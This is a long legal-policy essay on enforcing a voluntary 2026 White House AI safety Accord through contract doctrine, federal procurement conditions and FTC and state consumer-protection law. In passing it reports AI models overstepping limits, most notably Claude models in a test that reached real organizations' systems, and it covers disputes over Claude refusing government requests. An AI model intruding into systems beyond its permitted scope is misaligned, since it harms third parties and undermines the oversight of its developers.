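Dan Cohen won damages for a broken promise under promissory estoppel, which can make a promise enforceable without a contract if someone relied on it. In 1982, while working on a Minnesota campaign, he gave reporters court records about a rival candidate after they promised him anonymity. Their editors named him anyway, and he lost his job. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991) that press freedom did not protect the newspapers from his claim, and Minnesota's highest court then upheld his $200,000 in damages.

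General promises made to win a government's favor have fared worse. Ypsilanti Township in Michigan had granted General Motors tax reductions for its Willow Run factory, and the company's representatives had spoken of keeping people employed there if demand was favorable. When General Motors decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered the company to keep it at Willow Run. A state appeals court reversed the order in 1993, reasoning that companies routinely talk up jobs when seeking tax reductions and that doing so does not amount to a promise.

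A hospital that bought an AI system because of the Accord would have a claim more like the township's than Cohen's. No company promised the hospital anything directly, and "we believe each company should" is no firmer than what General Motors said. The hospital would have a better argument if it had waited for the December milestones and a company had then told it in writing that an outside auditor was examining the model. The company's letter would then be the promise, and the hospital would hardly need to rely on the Accord.

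Others might claim as third-party beneficiaries, people whom a contract was made to benefit. A California county tried this in *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011). A statute caps the prices that participating drug makers may charge clinics for the poor, and each maker signs an agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services to respect the cap. The county, which ran such clinics, sued AstraZeneca and other manufacturers for overcharging.

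The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the county without dissent. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that the agreements only repeated duties already in the statute, which Congress had left to the department to enforce, and that a suit on the agreements would in effect have been a suit to enforce the statute.

That reasoning does not fit the Accord neatly, because no statute underlies the Accord. The greater obstacle is an older presumption that members of the public cannot sue on a promise made to the government unless the parties meant to let them. New York's highest court applied a similar rule in 1928, after a warehouse burned down and its owner sued the water company, blaming low pressure in the fire hydrants. The company had contracted with the city to supply the hydrants, but the court held that it had not taken on a duty to every property owner in the city. The companies behind the Accord wanted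 their customers and the public to have confidence in the technology, but wanting that is very different from giving them a right to sue.

*Astra* would matter directly if Congress turned the four layers into law by having each developer sign a standard agreement with a federal agency, without mentioning private lawsuits. A customer harmed by an unaudited model could not then sue under the agreement.

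### Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding promises

Elon Musk signed the Accord for xAI four months after losing the best-known attempt to hold an AI developer to its promises. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that pledged to develop AI to benefit humanity, and Musk gave it $38 million. In February 2024 he sued in a California court, claiming that it had broken a "founding agreement" by pursuing profit. OpenAI replied that no such agreement existed. Musk had emails and a certificate of incorporation but no signed contract. He withdrew the suit and filed another in federal court in August 2024.

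Two of Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI and its co-founders went to a jury in Oakland in 2026, and neither depended on a contract. One was breach of charitable trust, which means using a gift for something other than its charitable purpose, and the other was unjust enrichment. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject both claims because Musk had sued too late. They never got beyond the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026).

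Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out that a ruling on a time limit does not address purpose.

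The case therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's founding promises were enforceable, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to enforce the Accord. Musk had given money for a stated purpose, which is more than any customer or citizen gave for the Accord, and he could afford years of litigation, yet he lost without a ruling on the promises.

State officials had already got more from OpenAI without a trial. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed its plan to turn its business into a more conventional company. In October 2025 they let the plan go ahead on the condition that the nonprofit keep control and that directors put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' financial interests when deciding questions of safety. OpenAI accepted these terms because it did not want the attorneys general to oppose the restructuring.

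### Toothless, or a useful start

Martin's objection to the Accord is mainly about money. An AI company will move staff and computing power from making models more capable to making them safer only if safety work is as profitable or neglecting it becomes expensive. Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it is under strong pressure to increase sales. A pledge without penalties does not change these incentives.

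Others object that the companies supervise themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that security laws would punish companies that neglected problems, but safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after harm has occurred.

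The Cato Institute, which favors limited government, considers the Accord a valuable building block. It argues that companies can adapt their controls as models change and choose auditors without government licensing, and that federal agencies could still punish a company that broke its public commitments. Audits would also help courts decide, after an accident, whether a company had been reckless or unlucky. The National Law Review suggests the Accord could be a model for legislation, because a duty to have working controls and independent tests would stay useful longer than detailed technical rules.

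Cato's claim that the industry's commitments are "explicit and clear" is hard to accept because the Accord does not define an independent auditor. Its point about courts is sound whether or not the Accord is a contract. If a company ignored a fault described in an audit report, the report would be strong evidence in a negligence suit. The December dates also count in the Accord's favor, since the White House commitments of 2023 had none.

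The agreements made by Martin's old committee show what a binding version would require. By law, they must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Companies accept them because the government can otherwise block their investments. The AI companies at the White House in September were not seeking any approval that Trump could refuse.

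## Using contracts and purchasing power to make a voluntary standard binding

Several of the AI companies wanted the government's business, although they were not seeking the president's approval for anything when they signed the Accord. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. If the government buys only from companies that meet a standard, the standard binds any company that wants to sell to it, even though no law imposes it on the industry. President Carter did this with wage and price standards in 1978.

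### Carter's wage and price standards

On 1 November 1978, with inflation high, President Carter ordered a federal council to set voluntary standards for the whole economy. Wages were to rise by no more than 7 percent a year, and each company was to keep its price increases half a percentage point below its recent average. The order also required agencies to make contractors certify that they complied. Officials applied this rule to contracts worth more than $5 million and expected it to cover about $50 billion of federal purchases, roughly two thirds of the total. If a contractor broke the standards, the agency could end the contract and bar the company from future ones. The Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Director, Council on Wage and Price Stability* (1978), written twelve days before the order, had advised that Carter had the authority to do this.

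Labor unions sued, and a trial judge blocked the contract rule. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed that decision six to three in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the steel seizure case was different because Carter relied only on a statute, the Procurement Act of 1949. The act lets the president issue directives that he considers necessary to carry it out, and its stated aim is an economical and efficient system of federal purchasing. Wright held that an order under the act must have a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency.

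Wright found that the wage and price standards could save the government money in two ways. Agencies negotiated most large contracts, including nearly all military ones, so a limit on price increases would directly reduce what they paid. If the standards also slowed inflation, later purchases would cost less. The trial judge had worried that an agency might have to reject the lowest bidder for breaking the standards. Wright accepted that this would happen occasionally but thought the savings elsewhere would outweigh it. He also pointed out that earlier presidents had used the act to forbid discrimination by contractors, and that Congress had not stopped them.

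The unions also argued that the contract rule was mandatory, and the statute that created the council said that it did not authorize mandatory wage and price controls. Wright replied that nobody has a right to a government contract, so a company that disliked the terms could sell to someone else. Most suppliers can do that, though a shipbuilder whose only customer is the navy cannot. AI companies can sell to businesses and consumers, so they would have trouble arguing that a condition on federal sales left them no choice.

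Wright insisted that the ruling was not a "blank check" for the president. Later courts have disagreed about how much it allows.

### Striking workers and vaccines

In March 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced workers on a lawful strike. The order covered contracts over $100,000, and federal contractors employed about 26 million people, 22 percent of the labor force. Clinton reasoned, much as Carter had, that replacing strikers prolongs disputes and loses experienced staff, which makes contractors less reliable. Congress had considered a general ban on permanent replacements in 1993 but did not pass it.

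The D.C. Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996) struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which allows employers to hire permanent replacements during strikes over pay. According to the court's decision denying rehearing, published by Justia, the government had conceded that a president could not use the Procurement Act in a way that conflicts with a prohibition in another statute. But it argued that it was acting only as a customer, and that a private customer may refuse to deal with a company that replaces strikers.

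The court answered that Clinton was regulating. The D.C. Circuit (2003) later distinguished buying from regulating when it reviewed an order by President George W. Bush that required contractors to post notices telling workers they need not join a union. The government acts as a buyer when it tailors a condition to a particular job, but it regulates when it applies a condition to all federal purchasing, and that condition must yield to labor law where the two conflict. The court found no conflict and upheld Bush's order. It also described the required link to economy and efficiency as a lenient test, which an order could pass even if it might raise the government's costs.

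President Biden's order of September 2021 tested how lenient courts would be. It led to a rule requiring Covid-19 vaccination for employees who worked on a covered federal contract or shared a workplace with someone who did. Seven states and a construction industry group challenged the rule. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that it was probably illegal.

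The government argued that vaccinated workers miss fewer days, which makes contractors more efficient. Judge Britt Grant accepted that this argument might be enough if the law required only a perceived connection to efficiency. But she read "economical and efficient" as a statement of the act's purpose, which gives the president no power. In her reading, the president may only direct how officials use the powers that the act's specific provisions give them. Those provisions let an agency specify what a product must do, and let it add restrictive conditions only as far as its needs require or another law authorizes. None of them mentions vaccination. Grant also applied the major questions doctrine, as three justices later did in the tariff case, and found no clear authorization from Congress.

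She gave two practical reasons for reading the act narrowly. Every extra condition excludes some bidders, and the act tells agencies to seek full and open competition. Congress has also passed specific statutes when it wanted purchasing to serve another goal, such as paying contractors' workers a minimum wage. She cited, among others, a 2018 statute on risks in the government's technology supply chain, which the Pentagon invoked against Anthropic four years after she cited it.

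The court narrowed the nationwide injunction against the vaccine rule. Appeals courts in Ohio and Louisiana also ruled against the government. The appeals court for the western states upheld the rule in 2023 but withdrew that ruling after Biden ended the requirement. The Supreme Court never chose between Wright's reading of the act and Grant's, so a president's power to attach conditions to contracts still depends partly on where the challenger sues.

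### An order on the Accord's four layers

Suppose a president ordered agencies to buy AI models only from developers with the internal controls, internal checking team, outside auditor and board committee that the Accord describes. The officials who write federal purchasing rules would draft a contract clause and publish it for comment. They would have to replace the Accord's "should" with "shall" and define what makes an auditor independent. Each supplier would then certify that it complied.

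A supplier that dropped its auditor would be in breach, and the agency could end the contract and exclude the company from later ones. A company that knowingly lied in its certification could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. The order's standard closing clause would stop customers from suing under the order, but the government could still enforce its own contracts.

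Under *Kahn*, the order would probably be lawful. An agency has an obvious financial interest in keeping models on its network from accessing systems they should not, and some models have accessed such systems in tests. Audits might make models more expensive, but under the D.C. Circuit's 2003 ruling that would not make the order unlawful.

The order would be much harder to defend under *Georgia*. Controls on a model that an agency is buying resemble an ordinary product specification, and an outside audit of that model resembles an inspection. But a board committee is part of how the supplier governs itself, and the internal team probably is too. Requiring a committee or team is closer to the vaccine rule, which concerned the contractor's workforce and not what the government received.

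An order that covered every model a supplier makes, including those no agency buys, would have the same weakness. Limiting the order to purchased models would be safer but less effective. A developer could build a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and leave its public models unaudited.

*Reich* would be a smaller obstacle because no federal statute gives AI developers a right to refuse audits the way labor law gives employers a right to replace strikers.

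### Agreements with a statute behind them, and without

The government can also negotiate with one company at a time. The strongest example is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Connor Martin, who negotiated for CFIUS, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that it has legal authority to compel companies to act or refrain from acting. For example, it might require them to keep certain data in the United States. The president can block a deal or order the companies to undo it.

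The committee's authority continues after the deal closes. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, whose largest owner is the German company Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile had accepted conditions in 2018 to merge with Sprint. The committee found that T-Mobile then failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and did not report the incidents promptly.

The Commerce Department's agreements with AI developers lack this support. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the department's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. They agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and to cooperate on research into their risks. The center does not license models, so neither company needed its approval to release one. The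 announcement of the agreements mentioned no penalty for withdrawing.

| Arrangement | What the company gets | What the government can enforce | If the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in a federal contract | A sale | The terms of the clause | The agency can end the contract, exclude the company and claim damages |
| CFIUS agreement | Clearance for an investment | Every condition, with continuing monitoring | The committee can fine the company and reopen its review |
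| Testing agreement with the center | Expert testing and goodwill | Probably only definite terms such as confidentiality, if the parties meant them to bind | The center loses access |

Testing can still improve a model's safety when the tester has no power to punish the developer. In 2025 the center's staff found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The company had its own reasons to fix them, since they put its customers at risk. The agreement is much less useful when test results give a developer a reason to delay a profitable release.

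Developers may still cooperate for fear of losing federal business. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) suggested that the voluntary review under Order 14409 may become an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts. It also reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-5.6 for roughly two weeks that June at the government's request. An unwritten condition gives the government flexibility, but companies cannot easily challenge it in court or prove they complied.

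### When pressure becomes coercion

The First Amendment limits what officials can demand through unwritten pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association sued Maria Vullo, New York's former chief regulator of banks and insurers. It alleged that after a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not threaten a third party with legal penalties to punish the group for its views. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo did not have to pay damages, because the law was not clear enough in 2018.

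*Vullo* would not prevent an agency from preferring AI suppliers that hire auditors, because the agency would be asking for conduct and not trying to silence anyone. It would apply if an official threatened to investigate a cloud company unless the company dropped a developer that had criticized the Accord.

The wording of a contract condition can also affect whether it survives a legal challenge. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for but could not make the groups profess its opinion as their own. An order requiring suppliers to sign the Accord, which states what "we believe", would therefore be easier to challenge than one that only required them to hire an auditor.

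### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an equivalent term into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon was using contracts as Carter had, but to remove a supplier's voluntary safeguards rather than to enforce a voluntary standard.

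Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Chief executive Dario Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth then issued formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts because the 2018 supply-chain statute sends such cases directly to the D.C. Circuit.

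On 27 August 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and it no longer claimed that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. Its remaining claim was that officials could not trust the company, but their own memo had tied that distrust to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the argument that a dispute over contract terms involves no protected speech.

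Government lawyers also argued that officials have more freedom to react to a contractor's speech than to a citizen's. Lin agreed that this is true when an agency ends or refuses a contract. But Hegseth had told contractors to stop even private dealings with Anthropic unrelated to the military, which is an exercise of power over the market and not a buyer's decision. Her reasoning resembles the distinction in *Reich* between regulating and buying. She also found that the company was entitled to advance notice and that the statute in her case did not cover its conduct. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

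In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation of Anthropic. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

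Under the 2018 statute, a supply-chain risk exists if "any person" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse tasks was manipulation and that Anthropic's motive did not matter, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Claude had refused some requests from government users, though Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Katsas rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

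Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that under the ruling a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that she thought Congress had been concerned with sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

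Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. This is a serious practical concern, because commanders need to know in advance whether software will work. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else and to keep Claude out of weapons that contractors build for it, but it does not justify banning contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Henderson has the better argument on the wording of the 2018 statute, since "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malice. Katsas can point out, however, that Congress wrote "any person" in that statute, whereas it limited the one Lin applied to adversaries.

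The two rulings are compatible on the statutes because they involve different ones. They are harder to reconcile on free speech, though Lin was also ruling on much broader bans by Trump and Hegseth. The Washington ruling matters more for contractors because the designation it upheld remains in force. Contractors must still follow orders to remove Claude from Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

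On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

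If the panel's ruling stands, it will complicate any order that makes the Accord a condition of federal contracts. The Accord's first layer calls for controls on what models can do in areas such as biosecurity. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and government lawyers later cited those refusals against Anthropic. A contract could therefore require a supplier to maintain safety controls, and the supplier could still risk exclusion if those controls blocked something an official wanted to do. The order would need to specify who decides when the controls can be overridden.

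## Enforcing a pledge as a public statement

A company that wants no federal contracts can ignore the government's purchasing conditions, but it may still be liable for misleading its customers or any shareholders if it falsely tells them it has kept a safety pledge. This applies even if no court would have ordered it to keep the pledge. For example, a judge who could not make a developer hire an auditor under the White House Accord could still stop it from advertising an auditor it does not have.

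The main federal law here is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, so a disappointed customer has to sue under state law.

### The test for deception

In a policy statement sent to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception. The company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead. The agency judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The courts have accepted this test. The agency does not have to prove actual injury, according to an outline of advertising law from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2025). It also does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

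A statement can be accurate and still mislead. In the 1980s Kraft advertised that each slice of its processed cheese contained five ounces of milk, and stressed the value of calcium for children. Kraft did use that much milk, but processing destroyed about 30 percent of the calcium. The FTC found the advertisements deceptive because viewers would think they were getting the calcium in five ounces of milk, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 1992.

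If reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But a seller is not liable for every foolish reading. The FTC's example is someone who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a company aims its message at a particular group, such as children or doctors, the agency considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline.

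The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that companies do not pay to advertise things their customers don't care about. It also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material. In AI cases, the agency would therefore not need a survey to show that people care whether a model is safe.

Puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take seriously, is usually not deceptive. Neither is an honest opinion whose source and limits the audience understands. However, the FTC rejected a puffery defense from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because its other claims about the antenna were so inflated that buyers might believe this one too. An opinion is deceptive if the speaker does not hold it, misstates its basis, or leads a reasonable listener to hear a statement of fact.

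### Applying the test to two sentences

The Accord opens with the sentence "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted by Republic World. A deception case over these words would be very hard to bring, because they express a belief about what companies in general ought to do and tell a reasonable reader nothing about how Google or Meta tests its models. The FTC would have to show that a signatory did not hold the belief, perhaps from emails in which executives ridiculed it.

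The materiality element is easier to meet, even for the Accord. The signatories wrote that the audits would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta posted that they should "give people more confidence", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). These statements make it hard for a company to argue that it was addressing the president and not its customers, or that the reassurance was irrelevant to them.

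Suppose a developer writes on its website, "We have hired an outside auditor." If it has not, the case is simple, since the claim is express, concerns safety and is false. The harder cases are like Kraft's. The developer may have hired an auditor to examine only the security of an older model, while users of its newest chatbot assume that someone has checked that product. The auditor may be the developer's own subsidiary, or may have reported serious faults. The FTC would consider the impression left by the whole page, and might need a survey if the misleading meaning was not obvious.

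The developer could avoid most of this by prominently stating which model the auditor examined and when. In its proposed July 2026 statement on accuracy in AI systems, the FTC warned that companies cannot bury a disclosure in their terms of service, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The proposal concerns distorted outputs rather than audits, but the disclosure principle comes from the 1983 test and applies to both.

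Silence is safer for the company because not every omission is deceptive, even if the missing information would help consumers. A developer that never mentions auditors has no general duty under Section 5 to announce that it lacks one. A signatory that missed the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor and said nothing would face greater legal risk, because the public had heard that it agreed to hire one. But the White House made that announcement, and the FTC would need to tie it to the company's own words.

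Promises about the future fall between the two sentences. The Accord's statement that the companies "are committed" to the controls and audits is neither true nor false as a prediction on the day they sign it, but it implies that each company intends to carry them out. If records showed that a company had already decided not to, its statement would have been misleading from the start. The case against a company that sincerely planned to hire an auditor and later ran into trouble would be much weaker, unless it left the promise on its website after giving up the plan.

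The FTC has had more success with promises about how a company treats existing customers. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the agency charged it with deception for breaking the promise, and with unfairness for applying the new policy to information collected under the old one. The agency has used similar reasoning against companies that misstated how they protect data transferred from Europe. A developer may therefore be able to withdraw a safety pledge for the future, but it should do so openly and has less freedom with customers who signed up because of the pledge.

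### What the FTC can win

In a first case over a deceptive statement, the FTC normally gets an order telling the company to stop, which most companies accept in a settlement. The order may also require record-keeping and regular outside assessments, and it can last for 20 years. If the company breaks the order, the agency can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook paid nothing under its 2012 order, which followed charges that it had misled users about who could see their information. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

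The first case against an AI company could therefore matter more than the lack of a fine suggests. An order not to misrepresent the company's audits would make a voluntary statement close to a legal duty, because each later false claim about them would carry a penalty. The company would still not have to be audited unless the settlement required it.

Refunds are difficult to obtain. The FTC used to ask federal courts for them under Section 13(b) of its act, which provides for injunctions. In one case, a judge ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies had misled borrowers about the cost of payday loans, to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorize such payments. The agency can still seek refunds under Section 19, but in a case about a deceptive statement it must usually first win an administrative order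 and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A subscriber who chose a chatbot because of a false claim about auditing could wait years for a refund and might never get one.

The FTC can seek penalties in a first case if the company knowingly violated a formal FTC rule, or knew that the agency had already condemned the same practice in a litigated order. No rule covers safety pledges for frontier models. A company may also agree to pay to settle. Holland & Knight describes proposed orders under which a media conglomerate would pay $880,000 over an "Active Listening" service. The company had claimed that the service used AI to target advertisements based on conversations picked up by people's devices. The FTC alleged that it actually resold email lists bought from data brokers.

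### The 2026 inquiry and the retreat in Rytr

On 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The inquiry also covers METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). Section 5 applies mostly to for-profit businesses, so METR is more likely to be a source of evidence than a defendant.

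On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials. It needs both to build a deception case because it must compare what a company told the public with what its staff were doing. Curi's source said the FTC also planned to make top executives testify.

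The incidents show how such a mismatch could arise. Anthropic ran tests with a partner in which the instructions told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines were online, and three models got into the systems of three real organizations. The first intrusions happened in April, and Anthropic found them only in late July. Brinsa (2026) argued in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the inquiry could turn companies' voluntary safety statements into evidence. A false instruction to a model is not deception under Section 5, because no consumer received it. If a developer had told customers that its tests ran offline, the same configuration error would have made that statement false, and the developer's good faith would be no defense.

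The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has argued that existing law is enough for now. At an event on 25 September, he objected to describing AI agents as if they broke loose with wills of their own, and suggested that the developers who instruct them should be liable for harm the agents cause. He also suggested that the agency's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. That month he questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

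The FTC can punish a company for misleading people about its audits, but it cannot order a company to carry out an audit merely because it signed the Accord. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece by Zweifel-Keegan for the privacy association IAPP, concluded that the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the Accord, which is true only in this limited sense.

Ferguson had earlier helped to narrow the agency's approach to AI. In 2024, under his predecessor Lina Khan, the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate consumer reviews in large numbers. The order barred Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that a general tool was not illegal merely because users might commit fraud with it, and that the order threatened to "turn honest innovators into lawbreakers". In July 2025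 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to reconsider orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and that December the FTC set the Rytr order aside.

The reversal does little to protect a company that breaks a pledge, because the dispute was not about what Rytr had told its customers. Nor had the complaint alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive reviews itself or knew that its customers would misuse them. The FTC has continued to bring cases over false claims about AI products, including the "Active Listening" case. But the reversal does show that an FTC order can be undone when the commission no longer supports it, so a developer under a 20-year order could ask a friendlier commission to reopen it.

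### State consumer law

State attorneys general can enforce similar laws against deception and can often obtain penalties in a first case. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October, accusing OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety.

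The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) treats OpenAI's public safety statements as marketing. One example is the statement that safety is "core to our mission", which OpenAI could fairly call an aspiration. The complaint has a stronger basis in messages assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and in advertisements that showed it giving advice on health and farm management without disclosing that it makes mistakes. It also cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". That sounds like puffery on its own. But if customers saw it beside OpenAI's claim that its agent beat human performance on data science tasks, a judge could treat it as more than puffery, as the FTC did with the "electronic miracle".

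In September Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The state could test that statement. Training records can show whether OpenAI paused, and its promise not to resume has a stated condition, though "additional safeguards" leaves it a good deal of room.

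*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) addressed whether a company's public defense of its conduct counts as advertising. Critics had accused Nike of relying on sweatshops in Asia. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities, saying among other things that the workers who made its shoes received at least the legal minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws, claiming that these statements were false.

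Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, where the First Amendment protects many statements even if they are mistaken. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Kasky. It held that the statements were commercial speech because Nike was addressing likely customers about facts in its own business, and states may forbid misleading commercial speech. The dissenters objected that Nike's critics had full constitutional protection while Nike risked liability when it answered them. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike settled by giving $1.5 million to a labor monitoring group, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

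Under *Kasky*'s reasoning, a signatory's statement that it has hired an auditor would be commercial speech even if an executive made it at the White House. The Accord's statements about what every company should do and whether Congress should eventually legislate look more like political opinion.

Kasky had bought nothing because of Nike's statements and claimed no injury. California voters barred such suits in 2004 by requiring private plaintiffs to show that they had lost money or property. California's highest court held in 2023 that organizations can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that a company's conduct forced them to spend money protecting their existing mission. The nonprofits that sued five AI developers in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 are relying on that theory. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they say the threat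 from advanced models made them divert resources from other work.

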